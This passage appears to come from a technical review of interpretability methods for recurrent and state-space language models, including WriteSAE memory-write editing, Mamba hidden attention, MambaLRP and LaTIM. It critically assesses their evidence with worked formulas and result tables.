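Suppose an analyst adds a small extra write $\varepsilon\,a b^\top$ to the memory at token $t_0$, where $a$ takes the place of a value and $b$ the place of a key. The analyst then runs the model on the same text with and without the extra write. Both runs add the same $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ at every later token, so those terms cancel in the difference $D_t$ between the two memories:

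$$D_t = \alpha_t\,D_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top), \qquad D_{t_0} = \varepsilon\,a b^\top.$$

Later tokens can weaken or overwrite the extra write, but they can't change its direction $a$, so the read changes by some multiple of $a$ for any query.

This calculation requires the gates, keys and queries to be the same in both runs. They stay the same for a fixed text because a layer computes them from the layers below, and changing the layer's own memory doesn't affect those layers. The requirement fails in an LSTM because editing the state also changes the later gates.

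Young, who published WriteSAE in May 2026, extended the calculation to the score that the model gives a possible next token. If $u$ is that token's vector in the model's output layer, then

$$\Delta\,\text{score} \approx \varepsilon\,G\,(b \cdot q_t)\,(a \cdot u), \qquad G = \prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t} \alpha_s.$$

Ten gates of 0.9 give $G = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If $b \cdot q_t = 2$ and $a \cdot u = 0.5$, each unit written raises the token's score by about 0.35 and, if the other scores stay the same, multiplies its odds by about 1.4. Unlike a picture of individual memory units, this result doesn't depend on the memory's arbitrary coordinates.

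The formula leaves out the overwriting. If one of those ten tokens wrote under the key $b$ (taken to have length 1) with a strength of 0.8, only a fifth of the extra write would remain, and the score would rise by 0.07 instead of 0.35. Young argues that the omission matters little when $b$ is nearly perpendicular to the later keys. That condition may often hold, but it fails when a newer fact has replaced an older one, which is the case the update was designed for. The formula also assumes that the layers above pass $a$ to the output without changing its direction.

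### Replacing a write with a learned feature

A raw write is an unlabeled matrix of numbers. WriteSAE is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of features and reconstructs each example from only a few of them. Its features have the same form as a write, $a b^\top$, so a feature can replace a write in the memory.

Young ran 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens through Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model, and recorded its memory matrices at layers 1, 9 and 17. Each layer has 16 of these matrices, called heads. For each head, an autoencoder with 2,048 features could use 32 at a time to reconstruct the memory. At the main head in layer 9, only 316 features were active on held-out text. One responded to pieces of newly introduced names and another to punctuation beside the numbers in a list.

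In the replacement test, Young took a position where a feature was active and replaced the model's own write with that feature, scaled by the coefficient the autoencoder had assigned it. Young then let the model continue and measured how far its next-token probabilities had moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For comparison, Young also ran the test with the write either deleted or replaced by a random write with the same coefficient.

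| Layer | Median change, learned feature | Median change, deletion | Median change, random write | Feature closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

At 92.4% of the 4,851 positions, the learned feature came closer to the original than deletion did. The 15 usable heads in layer 9 averaged 89.3%, so the choice of head doesn't explain this result. The random write did worse than deletion, so the feature's direction matters.

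Still, doing better than deletion is an easy test to pass. At layers 1 and 17, the median change with the feature in place was more than 70% of the change from deletion. The feature reversed more than half of the change from deletion only at layer 9.

A comparison with an ordinary autoencoder raises more doubt about what the features capture. Young trained one on the same memory, reduced its reconstruction of the whole matrix to the strongest single product of two vectors, and inserted that product instead. It beat deletion at 91.4% of the positions tested in layer 9, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. Young's explanation is that fading leaves one direction dominant in the memory. If so, almost any write in that direction might beat deletion, whatever the token had stored. Inserting the head's average write as a control would help to test this possibility.

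The result for DeltaNet, which has no decay gate, supports the same conclusion. Some learned features pointed in almost the same direction as the model's own writes, with a median cosine of 0.997, but features beat deletion at only 48.3% of 395 positions. Evidently, a feature can be similar to a write and still fail to replace it.

### How well the formula predicts

At the main head, Young reports a median $R^2$ of 0.98 between the formula and the measured changes in token scores. According to the appendix, Young estimated $G$ by least squares, with a separate number for each combination of prompt, feature and token, although he writes in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters. With so many fitted numbers, a good fit is weak evidence that the gates alone predict the size of an effect. The fit also holds only for the tokens whose scores changed most, and $R^2$ had fallen to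 about 0.05 by the fiftieth token.

A stricter test used the formula to choose a write that should raise a given token's score. The score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. At this head, the formula therefore predicts the direction of an effect fairly well but its size poorly.

Larger edits can change the text the model generates. Young inserted the chosen direction at three consecutive tokens, at three times the strength of the model's own memory writes. Target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with a third without the edit. In 900 further trials with much less likely tokens, the target never appeared. These results show that editing the memory can steer the model, but the inserted directions came from the formula,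 so they aren't evidence of what the model had stored.

Removing something the model itself had written to memory had a smaller effect. Young erased one feature's contribution at 150 positions where the feature was active, and the probability of the token it most promoted fell by a median of about 11%. That token's median rank before the edit was about 68,000, so the model was already very unlikely to output it.

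### Larger models and repeated training

The replacement test failed at the head Young tried in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Replacing a write with a learned feature beat deleting the write at 48% of 600 positions, which is about chance. The autoencoder had reconstructed this model's memory more accurately than the smaller model's, so poor training doesn't explain the failure. Young suggests that accurate reconstruction of a whole memory may be the wrong goal for finding features that can replace single writes.

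Some influence carried over to the larger model. Amplifying layer 9 features associated with sentence boundaries cut the average number of line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while amplifying random features raised it to 19.0. A similar attempt with proper nouns in another layer had no effect.

Results for other designs are mixed. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, replacement with learned features beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions, but the formula predicted score changes less accurately than a constant guess. In an RWKV-7 model, replacement stayed near chance.

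The features also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. When Young retrained it with another seed, fewer than 1% of individual features recurred with nearly the same direction, though the broad types of feature recurred in similar numbers. An auditor who reports that "feature 412 stored the customer's complaint" would probably not find that feature in a second dictionary trained on the same model, so such a finding needs support from tests that don't depend on the dictionary.

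### Circuits in Mamba

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits, which are larger than a single write and consist of internal activations that together carry information relevant to a task. They worked mostly with a 130-million-parameter Mamba. They copied a circuit's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and in separate runs they set the activations to zero.

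The circuits that Sunku Mohan and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders scored 0.72 for necessity, which measures how much the model loses without the circuit, and 0.58 for sufficiency, which measures how much the circuit can achieve alone. Circuits found with probes scored lower, at 0.55 and 0.42. The researchers conclude that no circuit is enough by itself and that the model's computation is "distributed rather than modular".

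The conclusion is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The account of the experiment includes neither a formula for the scores nor a comparison with random groups of activations. An incomplete edit can also produce low sufficiency, and some of the failed edits to the Sokoban agent probably failed because they were incomplete. Elsewhere, the paper attributes Mamba's computation to a sparse set of high-impact subspaces "rather than a distributed population of units". Both descriptions could be true if each layer relied on a few activations and a task needed many layers.

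The study also provides more direct evidence about distributed computation than about distributed memory, because a layer's activations mix what it has just read from memory with its processing of the current token. In some tests, the model had to complete facts such as a country's capital, which it learned in training and holds in its parameters. An edit could disrupt such an answer without affecting anything the model stored from the prompt.

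In layer 20 of 24, a single set of parameters helps determine how strongly new inputs update the memory state, and removing it changed 45% of predictions. Sunku Mohan and colleagues amplified 590 of that layer's 768 activation dimensions by a factor of 2 or 5 and reported an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The evidence for this benefit is inconsistent. They report the largest gain on an instruction-following benchmark, but in their comparison of layers, the same kind of amplification left accuracy on that benchmark at 72.5%, the same as the unmodified model's.

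### Memory as attention over past tokens

Instead of editing writes, one can work out how much each of them contributes to a read. Repeatedly substituting the update of Mamba-2 into itself gives

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Bigl(\prod_{s=i+1}^{t}\alpha_s\Bigr)\,(k_i \cdot q_t)\,v_i.$$

Each past value has a weight, which is the match between its key and the current query, multiplied by every gate since. If every gate is 0.9, a token ten steps back with a match of 2 has a weight of 0.70, while the previous token with a match of 0.5 has a weight of 0.45. The weighted values sum exactly to what the current query reads from memory. In Gated DeltaNet, the weight also accounts for what later tokens overwrote.

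*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derives such weights for the original Mamba and arranges them in a table with one row per output and one column per input, like a transformer's attention map. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, they can be negative and need not add up to 1.

A Mamba layer has far more of these tables than a transformer layer, because each of its many channels has its own. Ali and colleagues therefore averaged the tables within each layer and multiplied the averages across layers to get one map for the model. Positive and negative weights can cancel out in the average. Another version of their method uses gradients to focus the map on a particular output.

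The weights are computed with the gates held fixed, so they can omit the effect of a token that changes a gate. For example, a marker for a new document might set the decay gate to nearly 0 and erase the memory. Every later read may depend on that marker, yet its weight can be zero if it stored nothing useful. In deeper layers, a large weight on a token is also ambiguous, because the vector at that position already contains information from earlier tokens.

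### Relevance propagation for Mamba

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which had worked well on LSTMs when the gates received no relevance. They began with gradient times input and looked for places where the total relevance changed on its way back through the network. They found three and changed the backward calculation at each:

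- In Mamba's activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, they treat the factor $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
- In the memory update, they treat the input-dependent factors that control keeping, writing and reading as constants.
- Where the memory's output meets a separate gating branch, they give each side half the relevance.

Holding the memory's factors constant makes its update linear, so relevance propagates back to past inputs in proportion to their contributions. Hidden attention uses the same logic, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also apply it to the rest of the network.

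The MambaLRP paper tested the maps by removing inputs in order of relevance, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up. The score is the gap between the two results, and higher is better. For an image model, MambaLRP scored 4.72, the gradient-based version of hidden attention 2.68 and gradient times input −0.02. The rule for the memory update mattered most. Without it, MambaLRP's score fell to 0.14 on images, and from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews. These tests have the usual weakness of deletion tests, but the differences are large.

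Pitorro and Treviso (2025) compared both approaches with their own method, LaTIM, on tasks where the relevant earlier token was known. LaTIM splits a layer's output into one vector per input token, including the effects of the short convolution and the gating around the memory. In one task, small models had to copy a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend mainly on its original. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LaTIM scored 0.88 for the original Mamba, compared with 0.84 for hidden attention and 0.40 for MambaLRP. For Mamba-2, LaTIM scored 0.98 and hidden attention 0.79.

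MambaLRP did much better on the translation test, which checked whether a map linked each translated word to its source word. The table gives error rates for the 130-million-parameter Mamba on German sentences with reference alignments.

| Method | What the map covers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | Whole model | 0.50 |
| LaTIM, combined version | Whole model | 0.68 |
| LaTIM, simplest version | Best single layer | 0.46 |
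| Hidden attention | Best single layer | 0.84 |

The ranking therefore depends partly on whether an analyst wants to explain one layer or the whole model. When the correct alignment is known, an analyst can use it to choose the best layer, which gives that layer's map an advantage. For a new decision, nobody knows in advance which layer to look at. The reference alignments also describe how the sentences correspond, but a model may have used other words to produce a correct translation.

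LaTIM's split isn't exact, because a nonlinear function mixes neighbouring tokens before they enter the memory. When Pitorro and Treviso removed that function and trained the model further, the split's error fell to zero and translation quality barely changed, from 83.4 to 83.3. Developers might therefore be able to trace individual layers exactly with little loss of translation quality, at least in a model of 370 million parameters.

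The maps can also help explain mistakes. Pitorro and Treviso gave a Mamba-2 model a text that paired several keys with numbers, then asked for the number paired with one of the keys. In one example, the model returned the wrong number, and LaTIM's map showed that the model had not focused consistently on the right key.

### From one token to a whole decision

Most of these explanations concern the next token in a fixed text. When a model writes an answer or acts as an agent, each output becomes part of its later input. If an edit changes one generated word, every layer's input changes from then on, and so do its gates, keys and queries. The calculation for a single write therefore doesn't apply beyond that word.

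*Is Mamba Compatible with Trajectory Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) applies the hidden-attention formula to an agent trained on recorded behaviour. The resulting attention map can show how strongly the agent's current step weights each earlier step. But the earlier steps include the agent's own actions, and a high weight on an action does not explain why the agent took it. Explaining the whole course of action would require a separate map for each choice and a way to combine them.

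The number of writes also makes tracing difficult. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 768 memory matrices and writes to each one at every token, which makes 768,000 writes over a history of 1,000 tokens. Within one matrix, the writes' contributions to a read add up. However, the layers above combine the reads nonlinearly, so two writes can affect the output only in combination, or either can compensate if the other is removed. The attention layers can also supply a fact after an analyst has erased it from the recurrent memory.

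To trace a fraud decision in such a model to Monday's password change, an investigator would have to remove that event's writes from all the recurrent layers at once and run the model until it reaches its decision. The investigator would then repeat the run with the event also removed from the attention layers' record, and compare both results with the effect of removing other events of similar length. WriteSAE's replacement test changes only one write in one head and stops at the next token.
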